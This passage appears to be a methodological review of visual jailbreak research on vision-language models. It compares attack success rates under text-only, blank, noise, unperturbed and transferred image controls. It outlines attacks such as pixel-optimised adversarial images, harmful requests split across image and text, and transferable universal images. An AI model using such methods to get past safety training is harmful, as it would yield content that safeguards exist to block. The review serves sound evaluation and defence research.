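The visual jailbreak had a success rate of 94% with both image and text, 86% with the text alone, and 85% with the image alone. Adding the image to the text therefore raised the rate by 8 points, but neither input was necessary for most requests. Someone who saw only the text-only result might wrongly conclude that the image had little effect.

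There is no sign that combining the text and image attacks achieves something neither can do alone. If the text-only and image-only attacks failed independently, trying one and then the other would succeed about 98% of the time, compared with 94% for the combined attack, though it would take up to twice as many attempts. The combination may have beaten either attack alone simply because the two seemed to fail on somewhat different topics. MiniGPT-4 tended to reject the text attacks on crime, while the image attacks did worse on hate speech and self-harm.

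The statistical significance of the 8-point difference depends on which requests changed outcome. The text-only attack failed on 14 requests and the combined attack on 6. If adding the image turned eight failures into successes and no successes into failures, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.005. If it turned all 14 failures into successes but six successes into failures, the p-value is about 0.07.

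The difference between the two conditions is clearer in the query counts than in the ASR. Successful attacks took 7.46 queries on average with text alone and 5.34 with both text and image. The second average includes eight more successes, probably on harder requests, so the real reduction may be larger. The number of queries can still fall when the ASR is near its ceiling, so a study of strong attacks should report both.

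Extra attempts also account for a large part of the 94%. With only one attempt per request, the combined attack scored 45.0%, ten points above the 35.0% for plain requests. Seven lines of attack with one round each raised the score to 85.0%, and further rounds added the last nine points. If the plain requests got one attempt each, the 59-point gap between "no attack" and the full attack reflects both the attack itself and the chance to try up to 21 times. The three rows of the modality split are more comparable, if each was allowed the same number of attempts.

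The split also has weaknesses. The paper says it isolated the text and image components of its jailbreak samples, which suggests that some of the texts were written to go with a picture. Any references to the missing picture would then have lowered the 86%. The description of the image-only condition doesn't specify what text accompanied the pictures. If it was the plain request, MiniGPT-4 would have answered about a third of the requests anyway, so only part of the 85% can be attributed to the images.

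MiniGPT-4 is also a poor model for this purpose, and is now very old. It refused so few requests that almost any persistent attack would have had a success rate near 100%. The same jailbreaks, transferred to three other models of the period, succeeded 82% of the time on LLaVA, 88% on InstructBLIP and 75% on Chameleon, compared with 7%, 12% and 16% for plain requests. *IDEATOR* splits its results by modality only for MiniGPT-4. A split on the other three models would have been more informative, because their low baselines left more room for text alone to raise the success rate.

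### Early attacks that changed the wording too

The attacks that first made the case for visual jailbreaks have the same gap as the image-contribution control. MM-SafetyBench, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, pairs harmful requests with pictures of their subject and rephrases the text to go with the picture. *IDEATOR* reran it on four models:

| Model (2023–2024) | Plain request | MM-SafetyBench attack | Difference |
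|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 35% | 66% | 31 points |
| LLaVA | 7% | 46% | 39 points |
| InstructBLIP | 12% | 29% | 17 points |
| Chameleon | 16% | 22% | 6 points |

Each difference combines the effects of the new picture and the new wording, so none of them measures the effect of the image alone. The right comparison would have been the rephrased text without the picture. That text might not have scored close to the plain request, because wording that leaves the harmful subject to the picture may seem harmless to the model. The differences also range from 6 points to 39, too widely for any one of them to be quoted as the effect of pictures on safety training. Chen and colleagues add that the benchmark gives each request a single image whose content, origin and level of detail all vary together. Even with the wording held fixed, it could not separate the effect of a picture that matches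 the request from the effect of one that just shows something harmful.

HADES, another attack from 2024, hides and amplifies harmful content in an image. Li and colleagues reported that it raised the rate of harmful responses by 20 to 40 percentage points across models. Chen and colleagues cite this as a link between image content and attack success, but they object that HADES also changed the text of the request, so the increase can't be attributed to the image. This objection is fair, and it applies equally to their own increase from 1.3% to 28.4%.

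### When the words already describe the picture

How much a text-only control can reveal depends on how much of the picture's content is also in the text. In the older datasets that Hu and colleagues checked before building VLSBench, the text contained nearly all the content that mattered for safety. One dataset, for example, paired a picture of a gambling scene with a question about setting up a gambling site. A model can refuse such pairs without using the picture. Safety training on text alone raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of safe answers on the VLSafe set from 25.32% to 99.64%, about as high as the best training with images. On questions that don't describe their pictures, Hu and colleagues found that the same text-only training raised the rate only from 6.60% to 13.99%, while a basic form of training on image-text pairs reached 21.26%. These experiments test refusal rather than jailbreaks,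 but they show when deleting the image makes a fair control. If the text conveys what the picture shows, the request remains after the deletion and the model can still comply or refuse. Otherwise, only a harmless question remains, and we would expect an ASR near zero regardless of how the picture had contributed to the jailbreak.

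## Replacing the image with a blank, noise or an unrelated picture

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists four things besides image content that change when a user attaches any picture: the provider's preprocessing, the format in which the request reaches the model, whether the vision encoder runs, and the number of visual tokens in the input. Deleting the attack image therefore changes all four along with the content. Replacing it with a placebo image keeps them the same and removes only what the attack image showed.

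A placebo image also avoids a problem with text-only controls, which can leave the prompt referring to a picture that isn't there. Zhang and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 harmless but sensitive-sounding requests without any image. The model refused 14% of them with no system message (standing instructions that come before the user's text), 24% when a system message told it to respond to the text of the request, and 40% when that message also mentioned any attached file. Changing "file" to "image" made no real difference (39%). At least on this model, a jailbreak prompt that still refers to a missing picture may therefore fail because the reference makes the model more cautious, as well as because it confuses the model.

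The replacement image should be the same size as the attack image, because the size of a blank image can change how often a model refuses. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B with square white canvases 256, 512 and 1,536 pixels wide, which the model turns into 64, 256 and 2,304 visual tokens. Without an image, the model refused 54% of a set of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests. With the three canvases, it refused 73%, 76% and 86%. When they instead padded the text with about the same numbers of tokens of neutral filler, it refused 47%, 50% and 54%, so longer input alone doesn't explain the increase.

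### What blank, noise and natural images hold fixed

A blank image removes the most content. It has no objects, text or texture, so nothing in it can relate to the request. But people rarely have a reason to send a blank image, and training sets probably contain few. A model may treat it as a failed upload and ask for the picture again, which a judge would count as a failed attack.

Random noise has the pixel-to-pixel variation that a blank lacks, so it is a closer match for images that an optimiser has covered in faint static. But it is just as unusual as a blank, and a model may describe it as a corrupted file.

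An unrelated photograph is the most ordinary input of the three, but it has content. The model may describe the photograph instead of answering, or respond as if a picture of a dog were related to a request about fraud. With a photograph as the placebo, the content effect of the attack image is measured relative to other content rather than no content.

Researchers can also use one picture for every request or choose a new one each time. Zhang and colleagues sent the same file with every request in a condition, which guarantees that the image carries no information about any particular request. They acknowledge that the result may be specific to that file, and they did not test natural photographs.

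### A blank image can change the result by itself

A blank image, unlike an ideal placebo, often has an effect of its own. Zhang and colleagues sent 100 plain harmful requests to four commercial models, with and without a white canvas. The canvas cut the ASR of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 0%, with smaller drops on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (11% to 5%), GPT-4o-mini (6% to 1%, which could be chance) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (14% to 13%). On the open model Pixtral-12B, though, a blank canvas raised the ASR from 48% to 81%, with 37 requests changing from failure to success and four changing the other way.

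The extra caution on the commercial models also affected harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 63% of the sensitive-sounding set with the canvas attached, up from 12% without it, while its refusals of everyday requests stayed at 2%. *Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image* (2025) also reports that the effect of adding a blank image depends heavily on the model. Adding an image doesn't always have a large effect, though, and the unrelated photographs in Chen and colleagues' control barely changed the ASR on plain requests.

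These shifts make a placebo misleading when a study reports it without a no-image condition. Suppose an attack image gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an ASR of 18% on the same requests. Its content effect compared with the blank canvas would be 18 points, but an attacker would do equally well by sending the text alone, so the study would overstate what the image adds. On Pixtral-12B, an attack image that reached 81% would have a content effect of zero, even though attaching a picture raised the ASR by 33 points. That study would miss a weakness in how the model handles images.

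A presence effect measured on plain requests may not apply to an attack. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 100 harmful requests in four ways that raised Qwen3-VL-8B's ASR to between 17% and 63% without an image. Adding a white canvas lowered the ASR for three of the rewrites, significantly for two (by 10 and 12 points), and raised it by 10 points for the fourth (p = 0.052). The requests, model and canvas were the same throughout, so the wording seems to have influenced the canvas's effect. A study should therefore measure the presence effect with the attack's own text.

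The choice of replacement image can also affect how often a model refuses. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound sensitive was 22 percentage points higher with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate varied by no more than 8 points across images of different colours, sizes and content.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* gives a wider comparison, with ten open models and 472 harmful requests. It reports refusals rather than ASR, so lower figures mean weaker safety behaviour. Replacing a blank image with an ordinary safe photograph increased refusals on all ten models, by between 0.2 and 5.7 points. The differences are small, but they can change the apparent effect of a harmful picture:

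| Refusal of direct harmful requests (%) | No image | Blank | Safe photograph | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 76.9 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 77.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 99.3 | 95.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 87.4 |

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the harmful image lowered refusals by 8.3 points compared with the blank and by 14.0 points compared with the photograph. On Qwen3-VL-2B, it made no difference compared with the blank and lowered refusals by 3.7 points compared with the photograph. That model still refused more often with the harmful image than with no image. None of these figures is the single correct measure of the content's effect, but reporting two placebos at least lets readers see how much the measured effect depends on the choice of placebo.

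### JailBreakV-28K: text jailbreaks with four kinds of image

The best-known placebo result comes from JailBreakV-28K, a 2024 benchmark by Luo and colleagues. To build it, they paired each of 5,000 text jailbreaks with four images: a blank, random noise, a natural photograph from ImageNet, and a picture generated from the jailbreak's keywords. The fourth was not a placebo because it was related to the request. They sent all 20,000 pairs to ten open models and had Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judge the answers.

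| ASR (%), 2024 | Blank | Noise | Natural photo | Generated, on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.9 | 62.1 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 66.1 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 66.4 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 27.3 | 32.0 | 26.7 | 30.3 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 56.3 | 57.1 | 51.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 45.6 | 39.5 | 36.8 | 43.0 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 68.0 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 68.5 |
| OmniLMM-12B | 76.6 | 75.2 | 73.1 | 76.2 |
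| InfiMM-Zephyr-7B | 72.2 | 71.2 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B | 52.2 | 51.2 | 48.0 | 50.6 |
| Bunny-v1 | 49.1 | 46.2 | 46.5 | 48.5 |
| Average | 57.3 | 56.8 | 54.3 | 57.6 |

(The paper gives the overall average for these attacks as 50.5%, but the 40 cells average 56.5%.)

Luo and colleagues concluded that the effectiveness of these jailbreaks does not depend on the image input. This is nearly right for the averages. Success rates were only 0.3 points higher on average with an on-topic picture than with a blank, and the difference ranged from −2.6 to +3.3 on individual models. Most of the rates were also moderate, so an image had room to raise or lower them.

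The conclusion is too strong for some cells. Qwen-VL-Chat's ASR was 8.8 points lower with a photograph than with a blank. With 5,000 independent prompts per condition, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2 points. Many of the prompts share templates, so the real margin is wider, but probably still less than 8.8 points. Natural photographs also had the lowest ASR of the four image types on seven of the ten models. This fits the later finding that a safe photograph leads to more refusals than a blank, though Llama Guard's verdicts don't show whether a response was a refusal or just a comment on the photograph.

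The averages mostly reflect one type of jailbreak. Judging by the published percentages, about 4,580 of the 5,000 texts were "template" attacks, which add stock wording or an optimised string to the request, while about 340 used persuasion and 74 used a disguised line of reasoning. For the persuasion texts on InstructBLIP-7B, the ASR was 53.5% with noise, 52.6% with a blank and 32.7% with a photograph. The gap between the blank and the photograph was 20 points, with a margin of about 7 points either way, and InstructBLIP-13B had a similar gap. The choice of image therefore had a considerable effect on the persuasion attacks on these two models, but the averages don't show it because most of the texts were template attacks.

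### How the selection of prompts limits the result

Luo and colleagues selected the 5,000 texts from 89,940 that they had generated by attacking eight text-only language models. They ran every text on those eight models and kept the ones that broke the most models, about 6% of the total. Two of the eight, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2, are also listed as the language models inside three of the ten VLMs in the test.

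The texts in this experiment had already jailbroken several models without a picture, so it tests only whether the choice of attached picture weakens or improves a strong text jailbreak, which is narrower than its conclusion suggests. On average, the choice made little difference. The result supports the warning that a VLM inherits weaknesses from its language model, and it is a reason to distrust any visual attack whose wrapper resembles these texts. It doesn't show whether the picture matters when it contains the payload or when the wrapper would fail alone.

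The benchmark does contain 8,000 attacks designed around a picture, using rendered text and images related to the request. Their ASR did not exceed 30% on any model. Luo and colleagues did not rerun these attacks with a placebo image, so the benchmark has no control for the attacks where the image's role is least clear. They concluded that text attacks are more effective than image attacks, but the comparison is uneven because the text attacks were the best 6% of a large pool, while the rendered-text attack ran with its default settings and no similar selection. Llama Guard also helped choose the texts and then judged the results. If it wrongly flags some kinds of answers as harmful, those errors could have helped a text into the top 5,000 and then raised its score again.

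The VLMs weren't tested without an image either, so the effect of having an image present is unknown. The nearest substitute is a run of the same texts on the underlying language models, which gave an average ASR of 68.7%. Vicuna-7B scored 92.7%, compared with 59.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 27.3% for InstructBLIP-7B when those two received a blank image. These drops don't isolate the effect of attaching a picture, because a VLM can also differ from its language model in version, further training and prompt format. The two VLMs are listed with the same language model but score 33 points apart, which suggests how much such differences can matter.

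### An opposing result from the same year

*Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models* (Hao, Hooi and colleagues, 2024) reports a large effect from images. The attack starts with a picture that matches the topic of the request, alters its pixels with an optimiser, and uses several of the resulting images together. It was tested on MiniGPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, both already old at the time. Averaged over 13 topics, the full attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 77.75% on MiniGPT-4 and 82.80% on LLaVA, compared with 32.71% and 39.83% for plain text.

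Those averages include topics such as financial advice and government decisions, where plain requests already succeeded more than 80% of the time. Hao and colleagues compared image types on hate speech and fraud, which left much more room for an increase. On these two topics, plain requests had succeeded between 1.7% and 5.0% of the time on the two models, and the full attack had succeeded between 50.7% and 80.4% of the time. They found that adding a blank image produced a substantial part of the increase. Unrelated pictures, drawn from a fixed set of 12, added a little more, and pictures that matched the topic gave the highest ASR.

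The paper's explanation is that an image of any kind takes the model outside the range of inputs that its safety training covered. That would be a presence effect, but it isn't clear that the blank image was a placebo. The paper labels the comparison as one between types of "initial image", which in this attack means the picture the optimiser starts from, and states that everything not explicitly changed in these experiments stayed as in the full attack. This suggests that the optimiser altered the blank image too, in which case the increase combines the presence of an image with the effect of adversarial pixels. The full attack also uses several images per request, which may have given the blank-image condition more chances than the plain text had. However, the paper describes the result as the effect of "simply adding a blank image", which suggests that the optimiser did not alter it.

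Later evidence makes a large presence effect plausible in such models. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank canvas raised the ASR of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model, by 39 points. They chose this model because Wei and colleagues had already reported that a blank image raised its ASR by 28 points. So Hao and colleagues may well have been right about old LLaVA models, even though their own experiment can't separate the two causes.

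The two 2024 papers conflict less than they seem to. Hao and colleagues started from plain requests and found a large gain between no image and a blank one. Luo and colleagues always attached an image, so they could not have measured that gain. The papers do disagree about on-topic pictures, which helped considerably in one study and hardly at all in the other, but their starting texts also differed. A matching picture may give context to a bare request but add little to a text that already supplies its own story. The matching pictures in the multi-loss attack had also been optimised.

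Hao and colleagues also found evidence for a content effect when they paired images made for one topic with requests from another. Images for illegal activity also worked well for malware, but images for pornography did poorly on every other topic. All of these images were optimised, so neither the presence of an image nor optimisation in general can explain the difference. It could be due to how well the picture matched the request, or to a pixel pattern that the optimiser had fitted to one set of instructions.

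### A blank background that still carries the clues

*Cross-Modal Obfuscation for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called CAMO, which splits a harmful request between the text and the image. Neither part states the request openly, so the model must combine them to recover it. To study the image's role, the researchers compared three kinds of image on GPT-4.1-nano: one related to the request, one they call blank, and one chosen at random.

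The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 30, 31 or 33:

| Topic | Relevant image | "Blank" image | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs and explosives | 50.00% (15 of 30) | 40.00% (12 of 30) | 36.67% (11 of 30) |
| Drugs | 35.48% (11 of 31) | 38.71% (12 of 31) | 67.74% (21 of 31) |
| Suicide | 56.67% (17 of 30) | 50.00% (15 of 30) | 66.67% (20 of 30) |
| Hacking | 81.82% (27 of 33) | 75.76% (25 of 33) | 90.91% (30 of 33) |

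In the first row, the relevant image did best and the random one worst. The order is reversed for drugs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an unrelated picture disrupts the model's reasoning about bombs, while random visual features may happen to get past its safety training on other topics. With so few requests, these explanations are premature. The 95% confidence interval is about 33% to 67% for the 50.00% figure and about 22% to 54% for the 36.67% figure. The two differ by four requests, and the interval for the gap runs from about −12 to +38 percentage points. Without pairing results for the same requests, a study would need about 210 requests per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true 13-point gap.

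The drugs row is somewhat stronger evidence. The rate was 32 points higher with the random image than with the relevant one, with an interval from about 9 to 56 points. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.02. But three kinds of image and four topics allow 12 such comparisons, and a standard correction for 12 comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.004. These calculations treat the conditions as separate samples. If the same requests appeared in each condition, paired results could narrow the intervals, but the paper reports only the rates.

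Across the four topics combined, the ASR was 56% for relevant images (70 of 124), 52% for blank ones (64) and 66% for random ones (82). The rate for random images was 15 points higher than for blank ones, with an interval from about 2 to 27, while the difference between relevant and blank images could easily be chance. These results show no sign that relevance makes the attack stronger. Jiang and colleagues write that relevant images improve the ASR "significantly" for suicide and hacking, but on each topic relevant images succeeded on two more requests than the blank image, and random images did better than relevant ones.

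The larger problem is that the "blank" image still contained written clues, which the model needed to work out the request. All three images carried the same clues and differed only in their backgrounds. The "blank" image's ASR of 39% to 76% therefore means that the attack doesn't need scenery behind the clues, but not that it works without an informative picture.

Elsewhere in the study, Jiang and colleagues inserted a truly blank image whenever a test case had no picture, to keep the input format uniform. They assumed that the blank added no artificial visual cues, which the experiments of Zhang and colleagues make doubtful. The blanks probably did little harm here, because plain requests to GPT-4o-mini had an ASR of 0% on every topic, with or without image input. With a more compliant model, an inserted blank could have changed the baseline without readers noticing.

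Replacing CAMO's picture with a blank one would not show what the image contributes either, because it would remove part of the payload. For an attack like this, a placebo image can test the effect of the background, but testing the clues requires moving them into the text.

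## Comparing an adversarial image with the same image unperturbed

A pixel-optimised image typically starts as an ordinary picture, which an algorithm alters over hundreds or thousands of small steps. Researchers still have the original, so they can send it to the model with the same text to measure the perturbation effect, the part of the attack success rate that comes from the altered pixels.

The original image is a closer control than a blank or unrelated placebo because it has the same subject, size and colours as the attack image. Researchers also need to test the original with random noise of the same magnitude as the optimised pattern, to check whether any disturbance would work as well. If the noise raises the ASR as much as the optimised pattern does, the model's refusals are weakened by slight disturbances in general, and the optimised pattern has no special effect.

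Random noise can stay within the same limit as an adversarial change and still be a weaker disturbance. Researchers usually call this limit ε. An ε of 16/255 means that no colour value may move more than 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Noise drawn evenly between −16 and +16 moves each value by about 8 on average, but an optimiser may push many values to the limit. Shuffling the optimiser's own changes among the pixels keeps their sizes the same but breaks up any smooth shapes in the pattern. If the pattern has such shapes, a mirrored copy would be a better match. Researchers should also try several random patterns, since any single one may be unrepresentative.

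### What remains of the early headline rates

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Large Language Models* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack that later papers call VAJM. The researchers optimised an image to make MiniGPT-4 produce a small set of derogatory sentences, then paired it with 40 harmful instructions on a wider range of subjects. People judged ten answers to each instruction. The researchers also ran a larger automated test with 1,225 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset chosen to provoke toxic continuations, and counted how often the output showed at least one of six toxic attributes.

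In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) attacked a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2, using 100 harmful requests that they had not used in the optimisation. As a sanity check, they first sent the requests with an unmodified photograph of the Eiffel Tower, and 4% succeeded. The table shows the highest rate in each test minus the rate for the unmodified image. All the models date from 2023.

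| Test | Unmodified image (%) | Best adversarial image (%) | Difference (points) | Share of headline rate left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi, MiniGPT-4: attacks on identity groups | 26.2 | 78.5 | 52.3 | 67% |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 91.1 | 42.2 | 46% |
| Violence or crime | 50.1 | 87.3 | 37.2 | 43% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0 | 73.3 | 53.3 | 73% |
| Qi, toxic continuations: MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 67.2 | 32.4 | 48% |
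| InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 61.3 | 27.1 | 44% |
| LLaVA (Llama 2) | 9.2 | 52.3 | 43.1 | 82% |
| Bailey, jailbreaks: LLaVA (Llama 2) | 4 | 92 | 88 | 96% |

The altered pixels had a large effect in every row, but the headline rates overstate it on the weaker models. The success rate for disinformation on MiniGPT-4 was 91.1%, but the model already complied about half the time with an ordinary picture. On LLaVA, which had stronger safety training, the headline rate and the perturbation effect are nearly the same.

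Some of the differences rest on very little data. The percentages in Qi's human evaluation are consistent with categories of 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions, so the largest gain, 53.3 points for hostility to humanity, apparently comes from three instructions with ten answers each. Combining the categories using those sizes gives about 82% for the image with no limit on its pixel changes and 40% for the unmodified picture. Qi's group tried four perturbation limits, so choosing the best image also inflates the differences a little. For disinformation, the gain was 10.0 points at the tightest limit and 42.2 with no limit.

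Qi and colleagues did not report a no-image condition, so we can't tell from their results whether the ordinary picture had already changed the model's behaviour. They tested an optimised piece of text, but that can't replace a no-image condition because the text was itself an attack. *IDEATOR* reported rates for plain requests about disinformation and violence on MiniGPT-4, apparently with the same 40 instructions. Those rates were a few points above the ones in Qi's control, which suggests that the ordinary picture did not make the model more compliant.

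Bailey's group attributed the 4% to LLaVA's training on images, which may have undone some of Llama 2's safety training. The photograph could also have contributed. Either way, only 4 percentage points need to be subtracted from the rates for the altered images. Images with each colour value changed by at most one step scored 10%, and those with changes of at most two steps scored 8%. These results are only six and four requests above the photograph's, which could easily be chance. The rate rose to 76% at four steps and 92% at eight. A text attack on the same model, with the image input left empty, reached 82%, so the model was also easy to jailbreak without an altered image.

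### Would any disturbance have worked?

Neither study's main results include the original picture with matched random noise. Bailey and colleagues did add random noise to some finished attack images, but this tests whether noise breaks an attack, not whether it could create one.

Qi and colleagues came closer when they tested a defence called DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to clean it up. A cleaned image still differs from the original photograph, but it should have lost the optimiser's fine pattern. For the adversarial image made with no limit on how far it could be changed, cleaning cut the rate of toxic continuations from 66.0% to between 31.0% and 33.8%, depending on how much noise they added. The rate with the original photograph was 34.8%. This is fairly good evidence that the optimiser's pattern mattered, because the cleaned image was still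 altered in other ways and those alterations didn't raise the rate.

Cleaning worked less consistently on the smallest perturbation, which had raised the rate from 34.8% to 53.6%. After cleaning, the rate was 48.1%, 37.5% or 49.8% at the three noise levels. Most of the increase remained at two of these levels, although the paper describes all three as effective. Either the cleaning missed part of the pattern or something else about the altered picture was raising the rate. A random-noise condition, with and without cleaning, would help to distinguish these explanations.

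When the changes to an image are unlimited, the choice of control is less obvious. The finished image may look nothing like the starting picture, so the unperturbed original is just another placebo. Random noise also serves as a placebo, because there is no small perturbation to match.

### Did the images only continue toxic text?

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, questioned whether the earlier images could turn a refusal into an answer. Attacks like Qi's optimise the image so that the model produces toxic sentences word by word. After the first few words, the model is continuing text that is already toxic, so the optimised image may only help the model continue toxic text.

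Kim's group measured the effect of the text alone by giving LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP a clean image with sentence openings of varying toxicity. The least toxic openings produced almost no harmful continuations, while the most toxic produced them about 20% of the time, so the text can account for some of the harm. Their main experiment included RealToxicityPrompts, where 71.4% of the openings are explicitly toxic. There, LLaVA-1.5's toxicity rate was 63.8% with an image optimised in the earlier way and 45.1% with a clean image, so the altered pixels added only 18.7 points.

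Their alternative optimises the image to make the model produce toxic words after harmless openings. These openings appear only during optimisation, which combines the new objective with the old one. The test prompts are still harmful requests, mostly without abusive language. The table gives ASRs with GPT-4o as judge, counting only answers that received the maximum harm score of 10. "Continuation" is the earlier kind of image, and "benign-to-toxic" is the new one.

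| ASR (%) | InstructBLIP: clean | Continuation | Benign-to-toxic | LLaVA-1.5: clean | Continuation | Benign-to-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 14.3 | 48.3 | 76.4 | 9.2 | 15.9 | 47.5 |
| HarmBench | 22.2 | 39.3 | 68.3 | 22.3 | 28.3 | 51.2 |
| JailbreakBench | 15.0 | 40.0 | 68.3 | 16.0 | 25.3 | 41.3 |
| StrongREJECT | 34.7 | 43.9 | 53.1 | 12.0 | 20.8 | 55.0 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 24.0 | 43.6 | 56.4 | 27.9 | 53.4 | 59.2 |

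The benign-to-toxic image scored 18 to 62 points higher than the clean image, so its pixels contributed. The results on LLaVA-1.5 also support the criticism of earlier attacks. The continuation image added 25.5 points on RealToxicityPrompts but only 6.0 to 9.3 on the other four benchmarks, where at most 4% of the requests contain explicitly toxic language.

InstructBLIP doesn't fit the explanation. On that model, the continuation image added 34.0 points on AdvBench and 19.6 on RealToxicityPrompts, but we would expect an image that mainly continues toxic text to add more on RealToxicityPrompts. Qi's disinformation result also fits poorly, since a request for misleading medical advice needn't contain any abuse. The explanation looks stronger under Perspective, an automated toxicity scorer, by which the continuation image added only 3.6 points on AdvBench for InstructBLIP. But Perspective measures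 abusive language, and a polite answer to a dangerous request may contain none.

How much the new attack adds over a clean image also depends on the judge. On AdvBench, Llama Guard 3 marked 83.6% of InstructBLIP's answers as unsafe with the benign-to-toxic image and 62.1% with a clean one, so the altered pixels added 21.5 points. With GPT-4o as the judge, they added 62.1 points.

Kim and colleagues write that "the image alone" has to break the model's safety training. Their controls support a narrower claim, that the new image makes models more likely to answer harmful requests than a clean or continuation image does. To test the image alone, they would need to pair it with harmless requests and check whether the answers became harmful, but their benchmark results don't include that condition. The results also lack a random-noise control, though the continuation image partly makes up for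 this because it was also optimised, for a different objective. On LLaVA-1.5, the continuation image added 6.7 points on AdvBench, compared with 38.3 for the new one, so disturbing the pixels is unlikely to explain most of the new attack's effect on that model.

### Why transfer tests need a baseline for every target

Pixel optimisation needs access to a model's internals, so attackers of commercial models usually have to optimise the image on an open model, called the surrogate, and hope that it also works on other models. A transfer test sends the finished image to models not used in the optimisation. These targets comply with plain requests at different rates, so a high ASR may just mean that the researchers picked a permissive target, which the clean-image rate on the surrogate cannot rule out.

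Qi and colleagues did report a baseline for each target, and their full results show why it matters. They made four images per surrogate, one for each perturbation limit, but their main transfer table reports only the strongest of the four. The last column below averages all four.

| Toxic continuations (%), 2023 | Target without attack | Strongest of four images | Average of four images |
|---|---|---|---|
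| MiniGPT-4 to InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 57.5 | 55.0 |
| InstructBLIP to MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 52.4 | 45.1 |
| LLaVA to InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 46.5 | 37.5 |
| LLaVA to MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 44.8 | 34.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 to LLaVA | 9.2 | 17.9 | 12.1 |
| InstructBLIP to LLaVA | 9.2 | 20.6 | 11.5 |

The strongest image always beat the baseline, and the paper describes the transfer as consistent. But on average, the images transferred well only between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which both use the Vicuna language model. Between LLaVA and either of the others, the average gain was at most 3.3 points, and LLaVA's images left MiniGPT-4 slightly below its baseline. An attacker who can try several images may care about the strongest one. But showing that images transfer in general requires comparing the strongest image with a baseline selected from the same number of tries, such as the best of four random-noise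 images.

The benign-to-toxic transfer results have no clean-image row. An image made on MiniGPT-4 scored 80.0% on InstructBLIP with AdvBench requests. The table doesn't list its judge, but its figures for InstructBLIP's own images are close to the Llama Guard results in the main experiment. If Llama Guard was the judge, InstructBLIP's clean-image baseline was 62.1%, so the transferred image added only about 18 points.

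One way to avoid the problem is to choose a behaviour that the target would never show by accident. Bailey and colleagues optimised an image to make models output one exact sentence, which they did 0% of the time when given an unmodified image. A single image trained on LLaVA and InstructBLIP succeeded 99.8% and 80.6% of the time on those two models, and 0% of the time on BLIP-2, which was held out of training. The optimisation did make the sentence somewhat more likely on BLIP-2, so the image had some influence that the success rate did not capture. The successes can be clearly attributed to the perturbation, but producing a fixed sentence is a different task from answering a harmful request.

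*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), the broadest search for transfer, also found little. It covered more than 40 VLMs with different vision encoders, language models and training data. Images transferred partially between two models that had started from identical weights when one had received further training or additional image data. They didn't transfer between models trained in one stage and models trained in two, which the paper suggests is a sign that the connection between the vision encoder and the language model is important.

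A missing baseline matters less for a negative result like this one. If a target complies with plain requests, its ASR will be too high, so an image will seem to transfer when it doesn't. That error can't explain a failure to find transfer, although a real effect could be missed if the target's ASR was already near 100% without the attack.

### The 2026 claim of universal transfer

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* that a single image optimised on one surrogate model can jailbreak many other models on many requests. Their attack, UltraBreak, had an average attack success rate (ASR) on five other open models of 71.1% on the SafeBench requests and 52.2% on AdvBench, compared with 40.6% and 6.0% in a "No Attack" column.

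The "No Attack" column can't isolate the image's effect, because UltraBreak also adds an instruction to each request. The paper also doesn't specify whether the "No Attack" requests came with a picture. A separate experiment on four of the five models is more useful because it includes a condition without the image. That condition evidently kept the added instruction, since its rates differ greatly from those under "No Attack". The same experiment includes a simpler image, optimised without the constraints meant to help UltraBreak transfer.

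| ASR (%) | No attack | UltraBreak text, no image | Text + simpler optimised image | Text + UltraBreak image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench: Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.9 | 51.1 | 49.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.3 | 12.4 | 27.3 | 60.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80.3 | 92.1 | 83.8 | 88.3 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 46.0 | 7.6 | 47.6 | 66.0 |
| AdvBench: Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 27.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 35.8 |
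| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 92.9 |
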